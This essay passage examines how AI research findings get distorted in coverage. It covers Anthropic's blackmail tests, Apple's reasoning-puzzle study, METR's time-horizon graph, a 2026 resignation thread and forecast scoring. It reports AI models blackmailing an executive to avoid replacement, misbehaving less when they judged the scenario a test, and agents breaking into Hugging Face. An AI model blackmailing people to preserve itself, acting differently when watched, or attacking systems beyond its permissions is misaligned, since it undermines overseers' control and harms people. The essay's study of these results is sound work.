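Each model went through this scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Small changes to the scenario made a large difference to Claude Opus 4's behaviour:

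| Version of the scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | 96% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Both, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Model asked whether this was a test, and stated that it was real | 55% |
| Model asked whether this was a test, and stated that it was one | 7% |
| Neither conflict nor threat | 0% |

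Anthropic wrote in its summary, "We have not seen evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments". "Agentic misalignment" is its term for this behaviour. It also warned that the prompts put all the important facts side by side, which may have made the models more likely to use them.

Fortune (2025) reported the rates within days. It also quoted Anthropic's description of a separate test, in which a model could let the executive die, as "extremely contrived". But Fortune wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had "the lowest rate at 79%", when seven of the 16 models had lower rates. The mistake probably came from the first chart in Anthropic's post, which shows only five models, and DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest rate of those. The five averaged 86 percent, compared with 62 percent for all 16.

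A later article in The Jerusalem Post made a bigger mistake. It named the triggers and said the company was simulated, but described misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96 percent figure comes from repeated runs of one scenario, which the researchers had tuned to produce bad behaviour. Someone who read only the article might think Claude misbehaved in nearly every situation the researchers tried.

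Both errors make the risk look greater. But people who dismiss the whole study as contrived leave out that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about eight times as often when it had stated that the situation was real as when it had called it a test. Artificial tests may therefore understate how often a model would misbehave in a similar real situation. This result is uncertain too, because Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

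The 96 percent figure is also out of date for Anthropic's models. According to a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog, training on a small set of chats in which Claude gives advice about ethical dilemmas cut the rate on this evaluation to zero. The chats did not resemble the test, so the model probably learned something more general than how to pass it. The zero rate is not conclusive, however, because the model may have recognised the test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it concluded in 65 percent of runs that it was, and newer models may recognise such a famous scenario more easily.

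### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

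Reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles but did better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size, which the researchers called an "accuracy collapse". They acknowledged that their puzzles were only "a narrow slice" of reasoning tasks.

Ruben Hassid wrote in a widely shared post on X that Apple had "just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all". The post left out the medium puzzles, where reasoning had helped, and described a failure on large puzzles as a failure to reason about anything. Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers in their head but not twelve-digit ones can still do arithmetic. The title of Apple's paper encouraged the misreading, since "illusion" suggests much more than a limit on puzzle size.

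In a rebuttal soon posted on arXiv, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. The list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle may exceed the length limit on a model's answer. Apple's scoring program could not distinguish a model that had run out of space from one that had reasoned badly. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution.

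The limit on answer length explains failures on the largest puzzles, but not every failure. Suppose each move takes ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and an answer can have at most 64,000 tokens. A model could then list 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). The models Apple tested were already failing at around ten disks. They also needed tokens for their reasoning, so the limit may have mattered with somewhat fewer disks than this calculation suggests.

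The rebuttal began as a joke, with Anthropic's model Claude as its main author. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's explanation that what was "intended as obvious satire" turned out to look just like papers that people seriously submit to conferences. The rebuttal had already gone viral by the time he explained this. Kellogg's thread about the joke drew about 40 likes and reposts. *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) shows that within two weeks of the rebuttal, another paper had joined the exchange and called it "a compelling critique".

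Although the rebuttal was a joke, it was right that the river puzzle has no solution, and Kellogg thought the problems it raised were real. But people who shared it as a complete refutation of Apple's paper overstated it, just as others had overstated the paper by sharing it as proof that AI can't reason.

Hassid's version made very capable AI seem less risky, since a machine that cannot reason is unlikely to outwit anyone. It may also have made people worry about relying on systems that fail without warning. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the claim that such models cannot reason is wrong. Apple's narrower result, that the models of early 2025 broke down on long puzzles, may well be right.

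### The graph of task lengths

The third finding comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2025, it published a graph on which newer models could complete ever longer tasks. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain the measure behind it. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they then fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the time a person needs:

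probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope (β) of about 0.58. On that curve, the "five-hour" model would succeed on about 71 percent of tasks that take a person one hour and 39 percent of those that take ten.

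The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The newsletter Natural 20 told its readers that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks that took experts over five hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval that reached 98 hours. Natural 20 pointed out that 98 hours is more than two working weeks, then moved on to what made the trend "truly alarming". An interval that wide means METR had too few long tasks to measure the model well, so its upper end is no more a reason for alarm than its lower end is a reason for comfort.

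Other people applied METR's graph to every kind of work. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, quotes a prediction that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job on most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". In a follow-up, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to three to eight minutes on the visual tasks.

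Summaries can also distort the reported speed of AI progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the original graph showed task length doubling every four months. METR's long-run figure was six to seven months. Four months is close to some estimates for recent models, so the writer may have confused the recent rate with the long-run one. Over two years, task length grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months but only about 11-fold if it doubles every seven.

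### METR's corrections

METR has corrected its readers and itself unusually often. In January 2026, it published a list of misreadings, including the belief that an AI's time horizon is how long it can work by itself. AI usually finishes the tasks used to measure the horizon much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses similar misreadings beneath the graph and includes a dated log of changes.

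On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Other choices changed the estimate more. It fell to just over seven hours when the analyst left out publicly available tasks.

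Two weeks after the correction, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026), an essay about how people misread the graph, still gave the figure as "more than 14 hours". This matched METR's February announcement but left out the revision. In May, METR added a notice to the graph's page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A warning beside the graph is probably harder to miss than a separate blog post, though people can still crop the warning out of a screenshot.

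Most of these misreadings make AI look more capable and so make the risk look greater or nearer. Some critics err in the other direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the horizons Naam derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to using the graph to predict AI's performance on everyday research. But the derived horizons are extrapolations from a different index of AI capabilities, and METR has repeatedly said that its tasks are tidier than real work. The title therefore calls the chart wrong because of how other people used it.

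Marcus and Davis also go too far when they say that the graph cannot support predictions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend has also been useful for forecasting progress on software tasks, and if anything has underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already seemed much too conservative.

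However, equal steps on the graph are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The careful reanalyses seem to have had smaller audiences than the bold claims. Naam's post had 115 likes on Substack soon after publication, while ErnestScribbler's had 3 karma and no comments on LessWrong in its first week. The sites differ too much for a precise comparison, and readers may simply have preferred a broad argument to a technical one.

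METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds the caveat that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so this time anyone who shares the full title also shares the caveat. Newsroom America reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

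### Exaggeration at the source

In all three cases, the simplification began before the finding reached strangers on X. Anthropic chose five high-scoring models for its first chart, and Apple put "illusion" in its paper's title. METR's paper first appeared as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), without the word "Software". Marcus and Davis thought the paper was mostly responsibly written but that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the research itself, for using unrealistic tasks and for basing the human times on a small, biased sample of people.

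Health research offers better evidence of how much exaggeration starts at the source. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect stronger than the paper's, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals.

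| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every release led to the same number of stories, about 39 percent of stories would exaggerate cause and effect (0.33 × 81% + 0.67 × 18%). Roughly two-thirds of those would follow a release that had also exaggerated. The study was observational, so press officers and journalists may have exaggerated independently because the topic was exciting. It also measured exaggeration against the published paper, so it missed any that was already in the paper.

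Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more news coverage. If that holds for AI, researchers could keep their caveats without losing publicity. It may not hold on X, which ranks posts by predicted reactions instead of having editors select them.

AI companies have more control over the first version of a story than a university press office does. The same company often builds the model, runs the test, writes the paper and announces the result, and it may benefit if its product seems powerful. In the opinion article *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), Gebru and Bender (2026) accuse companies of showing off feats of hacking and mathematics that the media then amplified. They also object to the phrase "rogue model" because they think it shifts responsibility from the company to its product. Their doubts about the mathematics have not held up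 well, but their objection to the wording doesn't depend on those doubts.

In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which set off fears of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. A twofold speed-up doesn't by itself imply such a runaway process. Anyone who doubted a headline about the blackmail tests could look up the full chart and the control runs, but outsiders can't read the redacted passages in the METR study, so they can't tell whether the missing text would make the result more or less worrying.

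Platforms can still be partly responsible when a finding is exaggerated at the source. Researchers know that many people will see only a title, a chart or the first post of a thread, and that accounts such as AK's choose which papers a large audience hears about, so they may simplify in advance. Later writers also added their own errors. "Reliably" and "96% of tested scenarios" do not appear in the originals. One came from a newsletter and the other from a newspaper, neither of which has to fit a length limit on X.

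### How often caveats get lost

These cases show several ways a finding can change. A writer may mistake a selected chart for the full results, as Fortune did, or report repeated runs of one test as many different tests. Writers can also describe a limit on puzzle size as a general inability, or keep citing an old figure after it has been corrected. They tend to keep the number and drop the condition attached to it, much as people who shortened tweets in an experiment kept emotional words more often than words such as "maybe".

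But three famous cases can't show how often findings are distorted as they spread. People remember a finding partly because somebody distorted it and others objected, while accurate retellings attract less notice. For example, The Decoder gave both of METR's success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and explained that the top of the error bar was probably noise, and several retellings of the subliminal learning study included its main condition. The three cases also can't settle whether distortion usually makes AI look more or less dangerous, since a different three could reverse the balance.

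Researchers could estimate how often findings lose a main condition as they spread by adapting the method of Sumner and colleagues. They would draw 200 AI safety papers at random, list each paper's main conditions, and check which of them appear in the abstract, the authors' own posts, the most viewed posts by others and the news coverage. The margin of error for the share that lost a main condition at a given step would be at most about 7 percentage points. They would have to keep papers that nobody discussed in the sample, because otherwise they would again be studying only the findings that became famous.

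## A resignation thread on X and the backlash against it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X. His warning rested mostly on what he had seen and heard at work, so readers had no paper to check it against. The first post had 104 million views within a day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*), 169 million by 13 September (the blogger paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*) and 173 million by 25 September (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*), so about 60 percent of the views came in the first day.

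### What Coxon claimed

Coxon opened by accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The thread mixes things he had witnessed, beliefs he attributed to his colleagues, and predictions.

| Claim | Kind | Probability, condition or source |
|---|---|---|
| He did pretraining research at the two companies for three years | Observation | None, but employers could confirm it |
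| Senior people sound calmer in the press than in private | Observation | No names or examples |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Others' beliefs | No names, numbers or share of staff |
| Anthropic's staff think nobody else will act responsibly | Others' beliefs | None |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Forecast | No probability, and no date beyond "soon" |
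| The world is not on track to prevent a global race | Forecast | Worded as a feeling, with no probability |
| Preventing the race may require a temporary ban on improving AI | Forecast | "May", with no probability |
| The Hugging Face attack made agreements between US companies more likely | Cause and effect | Names a public event |

The last row refers to a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is the only evidence in the thread that readers could look up. Coxon also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI, but did not compare it with nuclear weapons or any other specific danger.

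Coxon doesn't give a probability for any of the claims. X's length limit can't explain this, since paying subscribers can exceed the standard limit and Coxon's third post, at about 340 characters, does. A belief that AI "could" kill everyone is compatible with odds of one in a thousand or one in two. Coxon's hedges and optimism about companies coordinating come in the sixth post. The published view counts are for the first post, so they don't show how many people read the sixth.

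His time at Anthropic was also shorter than many readers would have guessed from the first post. He joined in July, according to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites, so he was there for ten weeks at most. paddo also says four months, which doesn't fit a July start. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) mentions a report of about six weeks. That is little time to learn what people across a company privately think, though he had known people at OpenAI for longer.

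### Replies from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), soon replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

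This was more precise than anything in the thread, but "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 or 90, and Hubinger did not explain in the reply how he arrived at it. His forecast also covers a longer period than the belief Coxon described. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. A summary that accompanies paddo's post changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which makes the forecast far more alarming. Stanciuc changed "not clearly on track" to "not on a path". Both writers quoted Hubinger correctly elsewhere in the same articles.

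Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". These replies make it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone eccentric. They can't show what most people building AI believe, because staff who disagreed had good reasons not to argue with a former colleague in front of 100 million people. Lichtenberg also describes an open letter from July in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing development. The letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern was, although someone can favour slower development without expecting extinction.

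Outside critics mostly questioned the purpose of the warning. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is. That criticism fits a company's own statements better than a resignation. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, which suggests he was sincere but not that he was right. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) objects that he never told people what to do about the danger. He did appeal to AI researchers to call for different conditions, but he didn't tell other readers what to do.

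### Amodei's essay on pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay he had published the day before, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal fanatically.

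Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would require agents more capable than those in July and about as misaligned. Amodei also concedes the main counterevidence, that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The essay's forecast is more nuanced than any claim in the thread, but it includes no probability and will be hard to score. If no botnet has appeared by September 2027, Amodei could say that a swarm was capable of creating one but nobody let it. The forecast also concerns a much smaller disaster than extinction, so it doesn't make Coxon's central claim more precise.

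The essay is most specific about remedies. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

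He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He wants extra time now because he thinks today's models are capable enough for that research.

Coxon and Amodei differ mainly on how far to go and who should decide. Coxon welcomed pacing agreements between American companies and suggested that a ban might be necessary to prevent a global race, so paddo overstates the disagreement in saying that Amodei agreed with Coxon's diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) addresses the question of who should decide. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk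 welcomed Amodei's proposal, but Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and rejected the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of dice. The risk depends on what companies and governments do, so a legislator would learn far more from separate estimates with and without strict rules than from Hubinger's single figure.

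### Public attention

Public attention to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year, according to polling by Blue Rose Research that Johnston cites. Politicians reacted within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. But Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned.

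Other AI news broke the same week as the thread. On the morning the thread was posted, people on X were discussing reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, notes that the full problem turned out to be unsolved. Amodei's essay came out four days after the thread. Any or all of these could have caused the rise that Blue Rose measured.

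Other polls show what people thought after the thread but not whether it had changed their minds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Later in the month, Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and that people were much more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI threatening humans by itself. The greater worry about human misuse would be surprising if Coxon's readers had simply adopted his view.

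### The backlash

Opponents of AI regulation responded quickly. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR. Others argued that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack were old, but each spiked right after the resignation.

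Johnston concludes that accounts linked to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives produced and promoted much of the backlash. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy group Leading The Future. Around this time, President Donald Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". But some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype.

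The analysis appeared in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors and criticises AI companies, and therefore has a stake in showing that the companies' defenders are not independent.

The larger problem is how the analysis selected its accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts criticise Coxon. Fifty of them have industry links and post 40 times each, while the other 950 post twice each. The linked accounts are 5 percent of the critics but write 2,000 of the 3,900 posts, or 51 percent. A researcher who studies the 60 busiest accounts will find that 50 of them, or 83 percent, have links. All three percentages are correct, but they give different impressions of whether ordinary people shared the criticism. Keyword searches can also miss critics who avoid the usual insults, and those critics may have the better arguments.

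A spike after 8 September is also weak evidence of coordination, because everyone who cared about AI had the same reason to post that week. Similar wording would be better evidence. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) found suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Even there, some may have copied others without being paid. Payment records or shared drafts would settle whether the posts were coordinated.

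Critics of the safety groups reply that those groups are running the real campaign. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the people who worked against disinformation on social media, whom it regards as partisan censors. It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests. Its point about independence is stronger. METR would gain influence under Amodei's plan, and an evaluator may hesitate to criticise the company that chose it. Karpf, whose politics are very different, has a similar worry about self-regulation.

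### Promotion by those who warn about AI

Coxon's announcement was probably less spontaneous than it looked. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it with comments within 15 minutes. The newspaper must have known in advance. This is a common way to release news, and paddo notes that Amodei's essay also had a coordinated launch.

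A later, more damaging report came from the publication Pirate Wires, which said that the public relations firm DEY. had booked Coxon's interviews. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the statement in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. DEY. represents many prominent people in AI safety. One unnamed source said the firm had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, to coincide with Coxon's resignation. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. An article on the conservative site RedState, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), presented the report as proof that he had misled people.

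The sources are anonymous, and booking someone's interviews is not the same as writing their opinions. But a false denial would matter because readers have to take Coxon's word for what executives told him in private. Hubinger's reply confirms that some senior staff fear extinction, but not that executives hide such fears from the press.

Safety groups had also debated openly how to get the public's attention. In 2025, shortly before Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned advocates against stirring up public concern they could not control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* disagreed and called for a broad coalition to turn people's "anxiety and anger" into political action. A movement that wants public anger has an incentive to promote its least hedged claims. An industry that wants to avoid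 regulation has a similar incentive to promote insults.

Johnston acknowledges that many groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism. David Sacks and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had already suggested in October 2025 that some safety groups served hidden interests, which the groups called intimidation (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). A fair comparison would apply Johnston's method to both sides, searching for posts that praised Coxon as well as posts that attacked him, and checking who pays the people who wrote them.

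### Why the thread spread

Earlier warnings from people with more senior jobs got far fewer views. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over safety in May 2024, got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million. Coxon's job therefore can't explain much of the difference, although the standing of the people who replied to him might. The difference has at least five possible causes, and X has data that could help separate them.

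| Possible cause | Public evidence | Data from X that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | None on how X scored the post | Views from the "For You" feed among people who did not follow Coxon |
| Standing of Coxon and his colleagues | Better-known people had reached fewer readers, but none had such support from colleagues | Reactions among people who saw the colleagues' replies and people who did not |
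| News coverage | A newspaper interview 18 minutes earlier | Views by the minute, and how many came from links on news sites |
| Organized promotion | Three early shares and reports of a PR firm | Views that trace back to those accounts, and records of paid promotion |
| Public readiness | Widespread concern and the July letter | Reactions per view to this post and to earlier warnings, among similar users |

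In paddo's view, the thread spread widely because colleagues confirmed it. The timing is consistent with this. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number. The IDs in the links Lichtenberg gives show that Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread began, Benton after three and a half hours, and Marks after six. Most of the views probably came after Hubinger's reply, but they also came after the newspaper interview and the early shares, so the timing can't show which of these mattered most.

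Garfinkle (2026) argues in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old but people were finally scared enough to believe it. Coxon's thread drew fewer reposts per view than Sharma's earlier post. It had 164,000 reposts for 169 million views, or 0.1 percent, while Sharma's had about 5,000 for 1 million, or 0.5 percent. This doesn't refute Garfinkle, even though more frightened readers might be expected to react more often, because the share of people who react usually falls as a post spreads beyond those who already care about the subject. X could make a fairer comparison using only the first million views of each post.

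These causes also strengthen one another. News coverage brings readers, some of them react, and a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement then shows the post to more people. To measure how much ranking contributed, X would have had to withhold its usual boost from the thread for a random sample of users and count how many of them saw it anyway. It is too late to run that test on Coxon's thread, but X could run it routinely on posts that start to spread very fast.

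### Attention and argument

The thread clearly got more attention than earlier resignations, even if part of the rise in the polls was due to other news. It is less certain whether the attention lasted or changed any law. That same week, the writer Claire Berlinski called the affair a "minor social media brouhaha" and predicted it would have no effect in Congress.

The thread's effect on the quality of argument was mixed. It prompted Hubinger to state a probability in public, and it probably gave Amodei's conditions and proposals a larger audience. But much of the quarrel that followed was about people's motives. Of the four lines of attack that Johnston describes in detail, three target groups or organisations, and only the argument about liability laws concerns what to do. Johnston's own analysis covers who the critics work for but not whether they are right about regulation.

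Nobody has measured whether posts about AI risk became more or less careful after 8 September. Researchers could randomly sample posts by the same accounts from the month before and the month after, hide the dates, and have people record whether each post includes a probability, a condition, evidence against its own claim or an attack on someone's motives. About 400 posts from each month would be enough to detect a change of ten percentage points in how often any of these appears. Researchers would need somewhat more posts if a few accounts wrote many of them.

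## Forecast scores, structured disagreement and bridging notes

Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI could kill everyone but gave no probability, and nothing on the site rewarded precision or would have penalised an error. Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, pay people for accuracy, and researchers have paid opponents in the AI debate to work out why they disagree. X itself runs Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful.

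### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often score predictions of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

The score is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

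Suppose a researcher believes there is a 20 percent chance that a company will release a certain model by December. If the researcher forecasts 20 percent, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If the researcher forecasts 90 percent, it is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65. For someone who believes p and forecasts f, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f equals p, so an honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty. On X, the same researcher might do better with 90 percent, because a bold claim may attract more replies.

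The score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. If 30 percent of events of some kind happen, a forecaster who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but gets an average score of 0.21. Someone who can tell which events are more likely will get a better score.

Prizes can undo the incentive to forecast honestly. In a contest with hundreds of entrants and one winner, someone who makes extreme forecasts will probably get lucky, so a careful forecaster who wants to win has to make extreme forecasts too.

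### How forecasts about AI have fared

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The general public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well.

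| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
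| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey, and their median estimate was that AI would first solve a Millennium Prize-type problem around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the solution is validated, that forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.93² = 0.86, more than three times the penalty for a forecast of 50 percent.

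These misses are not independent evidence of bad judgement, because test scores, time horizons and revenue all depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd explains that nobody could tell in early 2025, and that many forecasts assumed it would partly fade. A forecaster who got this wrong would miss on all three measures. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but Todd's own errors receive as much criticism in the review as other people's.

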